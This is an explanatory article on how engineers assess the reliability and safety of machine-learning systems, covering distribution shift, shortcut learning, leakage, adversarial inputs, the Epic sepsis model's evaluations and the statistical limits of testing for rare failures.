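# Reliability and Assurance of Machine-Learning Systems: What Engineers Can and Cannot Show Before Deployment

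## What do reliability and assurance mean for a machine-learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use it to read scans, carmakers use it to find pedestrians in camera images, and today's chatbots are built with it. The reliability of such software is the probability that it performs its intended function under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. Assurance is confidence that the software meets a stated requirement, with a justification that others can inspect. Both ideas come from older branches of engineering, where they apply to brakes, reactors and flight controls. Applying them to machine learning takes some work, partly because of how models are made.

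### Training, testing and the accuracy figure

To train a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect images and people mark the pedestrians in them. These marks are called labels. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss adds up the network's errors on the training images, such as a missed pedestrian, a bollard mistaken for a child, or a box drawn a metre too far to the left. The US National Academies' consensus report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the loss rarely reaches zero. Even a network that fits every training image can fail on a new one. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the errors to expect on new images, but the proofs need assumptions that don't hold in practice, including that new images come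 from the same distribution as the training images.

Engineers hold back some labelled data from training and use it to estimate how well the model does on examples it has not seen. The simplest such estimate is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model gets right. A model with 97% accuracy on 1,000 test images gets 30 of them wrong. Accuracy is a fair measure of how well the learning worked, but it does not show which 30 images were wrong, whether they have something in common (all taken at night, say), how much harm each error would do on a road, or how the model would do on images unlike the test set.

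The figure also describes only the trained model, which is one component of the deployed system. The system also includes the data feeds, software, people and procedures around the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded repair procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong repair. No part of that chain appears to have failed when an engineer examines it in isolation.

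### What a reliability claim has to state

For Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim means something only when it states three things together.

- What counts as a failure. This covers wrong outcomes and also unacceptable ways of reaching a right one, such as an action that nobody authorised or a breach of privacy.
- The operating domain, which they call the operational envelope: the intended users, the kinds of input, the connected tools, and the drift and hostile conditions that the designers expect.
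- The evidence, meaning tests before release combined with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. If a team swaps the model, the prompt or a connected tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over allegedly misleading advertising gives an example of a number that fails this test. Workado sold a detector for AI-written text and, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model, which Workado had not built, was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. It also alleged that Workado had never tested whether the accuracy held for such text, and that the model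 was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text from outside academia, little better than a coin toss. Workado settled the allegations by consent order.

The detector may well have scored near 98% on scholarly abstracts, but the advertisement did not specify an operating domain, and its evidence came from a different domain than the one in which customers would use the product. The advertisement also did not define failure. Flagging an honest writer and missing a machine-written page are different errors that harm different people, and a single percentage combines them. The final order bars the company from making such claims unless it has what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence".

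Pan and colleagues make a claim about self-driving test cars that specifies all three parts: the failure, the domain and the evidence. The failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, and explicitly not a crash. The domain is public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019, for four named companies. The evidence is the reports that the state requires, together with the miles driven. Mileage changes the comparison between companies. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles against Waymo's 0.083. The claim is still narrow, because the count leaves out any dangerous manoeuvre in which the human driver does not take over.

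According to the engineers' association IEEE, reliability concerns whether a system performs its intended function, and safety concerns whether it causes unintended harm. A machine whose normal operation exposes workers to a toxin can run for years without a fault and be unsafe the whole time. A driverless shuttle that stops for every plastic bag is unreliable, yet on a quiet road it may hurt nobody. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that safety is a property of the system, never of a component. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by an engineer with more than thirty years in the reliability field, accepts that either can occur without the other but maintains that they are correlated in practice.

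Some of these cases depend on how failure is defined. If the shuttle's only stated function is to arrive on time, each stop is a failure. By contrast, when a system that generates answers detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person, Pan and colleagues count that as reliable behaviour.

### Safety engineering, step by step, with a learned component

Safety engineers judge safety by how much risk a system carries. The National Academies committee defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given setting. It calls a system safe when its risk is below that level. In mature fields, the risk can be very low. At the 2022 fatality rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Engineers develop such systems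 through a fixed sequence of steps, and a learned component complicates each one.

Assurance begins with hazard analysis. Engineers list the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to harm, and trace each one to its causes. Traditionally the cause is a broken part or a software bug, but a learned component can create a hazard without either. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, attributes such hazards to a latent weakness in the function that some condition in the environment exposes. For example, low sun behind a pedestrian might cause a network to miss the pedestrian even though it runs exactly as built. The list of such conditions is also open-ended, because new kinds of vehicle and object appear on roads even inside the operating domain. The National Academies committee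 proposes to start from a catalogue of scenarios (a right turn across a crosswalk, a merge onto an expressway) that divides up the whole domain. That seems feasible for an industrial robot in a predictable workspace, but it is much harder to know when the catalogue for a city street is complete.

Risk assessment comes next, and it needs likelihoods. Write $f(x)=1$ if the model breaches its requirement on input $x$ and $f(x)=0$ if it does not, and let $p(x)$ be how often $x$ turns up in use. The failure rate that matters is

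$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly for anything as complicated as traffic, so engineers estimate the failure rate by the average over $n$ test samples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j f(x_j)$. This estimate is sound only if the samples occur in the same proportions as inputs in use. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images. A test set with 5% night images gives an error rate of 1.45%, but the same model will have an error rate of 5.5% in a fleet that drives half its hours at night. Engineers call such a mismatch between test data and use a distribution shift. The Fraunhofer paper calls the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap. Closing it takes both statistics and qualitative argument.

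The method's most serious problem comes at the next step, writing the safety requirements. For a conventional part, an engineer writes a functional specification, such as a requirement to release the brake pressure within a set number of milliseconds when the wheel slips by more than a set amount. A team can still specify the result it wants from a pedestrian detector, such as locating a hazardous object to within 20 centimetres and missing no more than a stated fraction. But it cannot write down the rule for telling from pixel values that a pedestrian is there, so it uses examples in place of the rule. The National Academies committee views the data as the specification of a learned component, one that is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible reading from the other sensors.

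Engineers rely on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Networks can violate this assumption badly. In a well-known demonstration, which the National Academies committee reproduces, a change too small for the human eye to notice makes AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich. Engineers can still specify the training examples. For each scenario, they can set how much data to collect and along which dimensions it must vary, and they can plot accuracy against the quantity of data to estimate how much more they would need to reach a given target. A colleague can check such a requirement, but it constrains the system's behaviour only indirectly, through the examples.

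Machine learning also changes design. A reviewer can trace conventional code back to the requirement it serves, but can't find gaps by reading a trained network's parameters, which an algorithm has set. Training also tends to lower the average error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, which is dangerous when the rare case is a child running into the road. The committee's answer is to weight training partly by the harm in each scenario and to add safeguards outside the network. The designer assumes that the detector will sometimes miss and adds radar, lidar (a laser range sensor) or a rule that slows the car when the image is unclear.

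Verification means checking whether engineers built the system to its specification. The usual tools, such as static analysis of the code and tracing of requirements, require a specification written in words or logic. Formal proofs about neural networks are limited to restricted properties and small networks, so engineers rely mostly on testing. The National Academies committee wants error rates for each scenario separately, measured on data that an independent team has specified and collected.

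Validation means checking whether engineers built the right system for its purpose. One model meant to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would score well on test photographs from the same source, because bears would appear against snow in those too. Engineers can catch some of these problems by changing the backgrounds and checking whether the model's answers change. Other assumptions can't be checked before release. For example, a team can test a detector for unfamiliar objects only on unfamiliar objects it has thought of, and it learns only after release whether those resemble the ones the detector encounters on the road.

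The remaining step is monitoring, which for a mechanical part means watching for wear. A model does not wear out, but its surroundings change, so the committee asks for an outer loop in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them, retrain the model and validate it again. Each pass changes the training data and therefore the specification. A team that retrains has in effect returned to the requirements step, and some of its earlier evidence no longer applies.

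### The National Academies' diagnosis

The National Academies committee compares the best image classifier it cites with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The classifier gets 97.0% of pictures right on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so its error rate is thirty million times the baseline. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone. The comparison is rough because the classifier's error rate is a share of photographs, while safety standards often express failure rates per hour of operation. A camera that takes many images a second also gives a system many chances both to err and to recover. Still, the gap is large enough to remain after considerable adjustment for these differences.

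The committee sees machine-learning research and safety engineering as professions with different habits. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, contrasts the average-case accuracy that machine-learning researchers pursue with the worst-case accuracy that safety engineers worry about. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can achieve the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers aim for a model that generalises across all environments. Neither field can simply adopt the other's methods, because safety standards require traceable components, which large networks are not, and machine-learning researchers mostly use whatever data exists and have few methods for specifying data for a purpose. The committee therefore calls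 for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. Its research agenda covers tools for specifying data, ways to represent uncertainty, and methods for evaluating whole systems in their setting, an area that the National Academies report describes as "largely a green field".

The committee finds that learned components must eventually have verified levels of accuracy throughout their operating domain. It does not expect near-perfect models, and states that these components will never be perfect. Verification matters because a designer can build around a detector with a known 3% error rate in every scenario, but not around one whose error rate averages 3% and might be 40% at night.

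The diagnosis reflects what was known at the end of 2024, deals with physical harm, and excludes chatbots. It rests more on engineering argument than on a comparison of systems in service. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has since taken a similar view, arguing that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications has sharply limited its productive impact and will continue to do so.

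Pan and colleagues are less convinced that the foundations need rebuilding. They think the established methods still work once engineers reinterpret the terms, counting retraining as a repair and measuring use in tool calls instead of miles, so a reliability engineer can begin without a new statistical method. But for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, they know of no field repository that pairs each failure with how much the system was used and under what conditions. Without one, engineers cannot turn a count of incidents into a failure rate.

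## Why do models that pass their tests fail in use?

A model's failure rate in use depends on which inputs it receives and which of them it gets wrong, and a test can mislead engineers about both. The inputs in use may differ from the test inputs because conditions differ or because someone picks inputs that cause errors. The model may have learned a rule that works only on data like the test data, or the test may contain information that gives away the answers. Several of these problems affected the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that hundreds of US hospitals use to spot patients at risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Researchers have evaluated it repeatedly since 2021, so it appears throughout this section.

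### Distribution shift

Some shifts occur because the training data include little or nothing from part of the operating domain. A network that learned stop signs from ordinary photographs has trouble with signs in harsh weather. In a drone-racing example from the National Academies committee, software that had learned to fly by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it on a slightly altered track.

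Failures also occur in commercial service. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company halted operations for the day. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, adds that the sudden, widespread stoppages appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote operators. The problem may therefore have been as much in the staffing plan as in the driving software, since a plan that copes with one failed signal can fail when signals go out across a whole district.

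Engineers often fill gaps in training data with simulation, which introduces its own distribution shift. They can make a simulated child run into the road ten thousand times without hurting anyone, but the model then learns the simulator's regularities, including any that real roads lack, such as unnaturally clean edges or uniform light. Engineers need real data to measure how much this matters, and such data is scarcest for the rare and dangerous scenarios where they rely on simulation most.

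A shift can also occur when only the proportions of familiar kinds of input change, as with the detector whose test set had too few night images. The National Academies committee says this often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

The sepsis model shows a similar pattern. Researchers measured its performance at nine US hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be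 most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

Models pretrained on very large and varied datasets should have fewer gaps in coverage, but a team has to measure how much this helps in the particular hospital or city where it will use the model. Carchidi argues that general-purpose language models have, if anything, made the reliability problem worse, because companies deployed them widely without the long period of testing that other technologies went through.

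### Shortcut learning

Training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, whatever the reason. The classifier that took snow as evidence of a bear could separate its training photographs without learning the shape of a bear. The National Academies committee calls deep networks "lazy" because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate the classes it was given.

Hospital records contain many potential shortcuts because they describe what doctors did as well as the patient's condition. Doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they already suspect an infection. A model can therefore predict sepsis quite well by detecting that a doctor has begun to look for it, but that prediction comes too late to help.

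The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that looked for this effect in the Epic model. The researchers took the scores the model had produced in routine use for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated how often a patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it. Random guessing would get 50%. The result was 87% when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

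The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Part of the drop may also occur because early sepsis has vague symptoms, which make it harder for any model to detect. Either way, at 53%, the tool offers a hospital almost nothing at the time when a warning would be most valuable.

Engineers usually look for shortcuts by testing a model at a second hospital. This works when the shortcut is local, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. It would probably not have caught a sepsis model's reliance on culture orders, because doctors everywhere order cultures when they suspect sepsis, so the model could score well in every hospital. The researchers exposed the problem by dividing the data by time. A larger model trained on the same records wouldn't avoid the shortcut, because the orders would lower its loss too.

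### Underspecification

Sometimes several rules fit the data equally well, and nothing in the data decides which one the model learns. A simplified version of the bear classifier shows how. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ if the animal has the shape of a bear and $-1$ if it has the shape of a dog. Let $x_2$ be $+1$ if there is snow in the picture and $-1$ if there is none. The classifier computes

$$s = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

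and answers "bear" when $s$ is positive. Suppose that in all the available photographs the bears stand in snow and the dogs do not. Then $x_1 = x_2$ in every picture, so $s = x_1$ whatever the value of $w$. Every possible classifier of this form gets 100% in training and 100% on the held-out test. For a bear on grass, however, $s = 2w - 1$, and the answer is right only if $w$ is above one half. Ten thousand more photographs of bears in snow would not help to choose $w$. One photograph of a bear on grass would rule out half the range.

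D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought this problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Models with equal test scores can behave differently in use because the data do not determine which of them training produces. In a neural network, the result may depend on the random numbers from which training starts. A team that retrains a deployed model and gets the same test score has therefore not shown that the new model will behave like the old one.

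Engineers can partly measure this problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes training several models under constraints that bring out features ordinary training misses. The number of models that can be trained this way indicates how far the data are from determining a unique solution, and so how much to trust any single model. A simpler method is to train the same model several times and look at the inputs on which the copies disagree. But agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the copies may all have learned the same shortcut.

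A bigger network usually has more ways to fit the same data, so it does not remove the ambiguity. More varied data can remove some of it, which is one reason to expect broad pretraining to help. A hospital that buys a finished model gets one copy and cannot retrain it, so it has to ask the supplier for the comparison.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the answers in a held-out test gets into training. It can happen through duplication, as when one scan of a patient goes into the training set and another into the test set. If a fifth of the test images are near copies of training images, a model that gets all of those right and 80% of the others will score 84%.

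Test data can also leak into training while the data is being prepared. Suppose a team has 5,000 measurements for each of 50 patients and first picks the few measurements that best track the diagnosis, using all 50 patients. Some will track it by chance. If the team then splits the patients into training and test groups, those chance matches will hold in both groups, and a model with no predictive value will score well on the test. The team can prevent this by splitting the data first and making every later choice using only the training group.

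Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) write in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that leakage has long been recognised as a leading cause of errors in machine-learning applications. They focus on research that uses a model's performance as the evidence for a scientific claim. Leakage is especially damaging in such research because the model may never be put into use, where its failures would show up.

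Knowledge of the outcome can also contaminate a model's evaluation, even if its training was clean. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), examined this problem in the second version of the Epic model, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model issues a new score every 15 minutes, but researchers commonly reduce each stay to a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. An analyst can pick out those eight hours only by knowing when the sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows in advance.

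Scored in this way, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 86% of the time. The researchers then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The figure dropped to 62%, and the number of false alarms for each true one rose from six to 24. The single-score method discards false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. It also benefits from the short stays of healthier patients, which leave less time for false alarms. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but Tuttle and colleagues do not consider it definitive, because its results depend on the time windows the analyst chooses.

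Large pretrained models make leakage harder to rule out. If the supplier does not disclose the training data, a buyer cannot check whether it overlaps with a public test set. The safest test data are records created after the model's training ended, or records that have never left the buyer's systems.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker does not have to wait for an input that the model gets wrong. Where training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, an attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

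$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ is the loss, and the condition under the maximum means that no single colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

Small changes to an image can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. If a model's score were a simple weighted sum of the colour values, with weights $w_i$, the attacker could shift every value by $\epsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, and move the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and the weights average 0.1 in size, the score moves by about 9. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but under small changes to the input many behave enough like one for the same thing to happen.

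RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defences against such attacks. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In April 2026 the leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. A network with ordinary training scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so its high test score was no evidence that it could withstand an attacker.

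Most of the defences rely on adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. It has brought considerable progress since a well-known 2018 model reached a robust accuracy of 44%, but even the best model still fails on a quarter of the images. That model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Robust accuracy rises with network size, from 58.5% to 63.4% to 66.1% for three networks on RobustBench that used the same method and the same 100 million synthetic images. On a harder task, with 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

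Reported robustness also tends to fall when someone designs an attack for the particular defence. One entry scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks, which would have ranked it first, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The reported figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

The defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 robust models on four benchmarks. The average gap between the robust models and the best undefended model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because many robust models use older network designs. Among robust models that had an undefended counterpart of exactly the same design, the average gap was between 4 and 14 points. A company that expects few attacks could easily lose more from the extra everyday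 errors than it gains from the protection.

A robustness claim must specify the size of the attack, just as a reliability claim must specify the operating domain. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to attacks that change any number of pixels by an almost invisible amount. A sticker on a road sign falls outside that limit because it changes a few pixels a great deal, and researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers. Mathematical proofs of robustness also exist, but they cover similarly narrow kinds of attack. For many systems, engineers first need to establish whether anybody would profit from an attack. Many people would gain from fooling a fraud detector, but probably few would gain from fooling a sepsis model.

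### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, developed and validated its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released the first version in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

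The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

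Many of the sepsis patients the model identified were already receiving treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference from Epic's figures to two choices in the model's development. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counted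 as sepsis and when it began. The Michigan definition comes much closer to what a hospital wants from an early warning.

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the study used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before deployment. It said the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also counted the 183 patients as a benefit, because the model would likely have identified people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

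The argument about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it also misses more cases, and the model was already missing two thirds. More importantly, the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not raise it from 0.63. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger. Whether finding them justifies alerts on nearly 7,000 patients depends on how much staff time the alerts take and what the staff would otherwise do with that time, which the study did not measure.

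Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site. The shortcut also appears much weaker. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

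The update fixed a good deal. Without any local adjustment, Tuttle and colleagues got a similar figure (0.86 by the single-score method), which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the redesign itself. But several problems remain.

- The model behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy its neighbour's setting.
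- Most alerts are still false. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.
- The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the model could produce a usable score, and the study left them out. Counting them, the threshold that catches 60% of cases there would catch only about 42%.

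Researchers also disagree about silencing, which stops repeat alerts on a patient for some hours. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that it substantially cuts the number of alerts, and they recommend it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silences the true alarm that would have followed. A hospital that tests the model without its silencing rule has therefore tested a different system from the one it will run.

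The new results may overstate the model's accuracy. The alerts were live during the four-system study, so they may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on such orders. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is some reassurance. They did not study whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version.

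### What a team can check before release

Each cause calls for its own check, and each check leaves something open.

| Cause | What a team can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Error rates for each part of the operating domain, on recent data from the site itself | Conditions that nobody thought to list, and changes after release |
| Shortcut learning | Whether accuracy survives the removal of a suspect feature, or of data recorded after the moment when a prediction is useful | Shortcuts that nobody suspects |
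| Underspecification | Whether repeated training runs disagree on unusual inputs | Whether models that agree share the same mistake |
| Leakage | Whether patients, sites or dates overlap between training and test data, and whether each input exists at the time of prediction | What a supplier's undisclosed training data contained |
| Adversarial inputs | Accuracy under known attacks of a stated size, including attacks adapted to the defence | Attacks of another kind, or ones that nobody has invented yet |

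For a system like the sepsis model, the most useful check is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its output. The Tufts hospitals in Boston ran the second version this way. A silent trial uses the site's own mix of patients, and the model gets each piece of data only when the hospital does. If the analysts score each prediction as it was made, the trial can reveal a shifted population, a shortcut that depends on late data, and an inflated test score. It cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts.

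A test also needs enough cases. The Tufts hospitals recorded 1,049 cases of sepsis in two and a half months, which is plenty to estimate how often the model misses one. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 stays would have happened about three times in that period, too few to estimate its rate reliably.

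## How much can testing, formal proof and operating records establish?

A short formula gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about rare failures. For the rarest and most serious failures, engineers cannot run that many trials, so they also use prior evidence, simulation, operating records and mathematical proof. Each of these requires assumptions that a plain test does not.

### The bound from failure-free tests

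Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A team that wants to show that the failure probability is below $p$ can choose $n$ so large that a system at the limit would get through only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

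The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. A claim that the failure probability is below 0.001 requires 2,995 failure-free trials, and a claim that it is below 0.0001 requires 29,956. For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. A claim of less than one failure per billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

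Engineers say that such a test shows the claim "with 95% confidence". This means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test. The test can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

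One failure raises the number of trials required from about $3/p$ to about $4.74/p$, because the team must now calculate how often a system at the limit would fail at most once. With one failure in 2,995 trials, the team can claim only that the failure probability is below 0.0016. To support the original claim of 0.001, it would need about 4,740 trials, and it must choose that number before it starts. If it instead plans to stop at 2,995 trials when there are no failures and continue to 4,740 when there is one, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team repairs the fault, it has a different system and must restart the count.

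The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that their inputs occur in the same proportions as in use. A hundred seconds of video contains about 3,000 frames, but they all show one street in one light, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Running an agent 3,000 times on one task measures its consistency on that task, not its reliability across the tasks it will meet in use. Someone must also know the right answer for every trial.

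These conditions are demanding but achievable for many uses of machine learning. A hospital can collect 3,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses and may only need a failure probability below 0.001, whereas aircraft controls need a far lower one.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft and reactors, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, but its inputs arrive in a random sequence, so its failures are also random and can be analyzed statistically. A typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.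 Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average to 114 years.

Developers also fix the bugs that testing finds, and reliability growth models use the record of past fixes to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli applied such models to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. However, each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and takes longer to appear, and the wait for the 23rd alone would be 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

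Another approach borrows from hardware, where engineers install three computers and take a majority vote. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is about $3p^2$ per input, or three in a trillion. At one input per second, the probability of failure over an hour is then about $10^{-8}$. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

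So everything depends on the versions failing independently, and there is little reason to expect that they will. Separate power supplies fail for separate physical reasons, but programmers working from the same specification can find the same parts hard. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. A team also cannot establish independence by testing, because coincident failures may be frequent enough to cause harm but too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

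Engineers have even less reason to assume that neural networks trained on the same data fail independently, since the networks can learn the same shortcut. Any system of supposedly separate safeguards has the same problem.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose that the observer begins with no view about the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of no failure in the next $t$ hours is

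$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through another year. To put the chance of failure on the next ten-hour flight at one in a billion, the observer would need a record of about 10¹⁰ hours without failure, the same impossible figure as in the NASA argument. An observer with strong grounds for optimism could accept a shorter record, but most of the confidence would then come from those grounds rather than from the tests.

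For failure rates below one in ten million hours, Butler and Finelli saw only two options and found neither appealing. Engineers could accept a weaker requirement or stop trying to establish the rate by experiment.

### Prior evidence, accelerated tests and simulation

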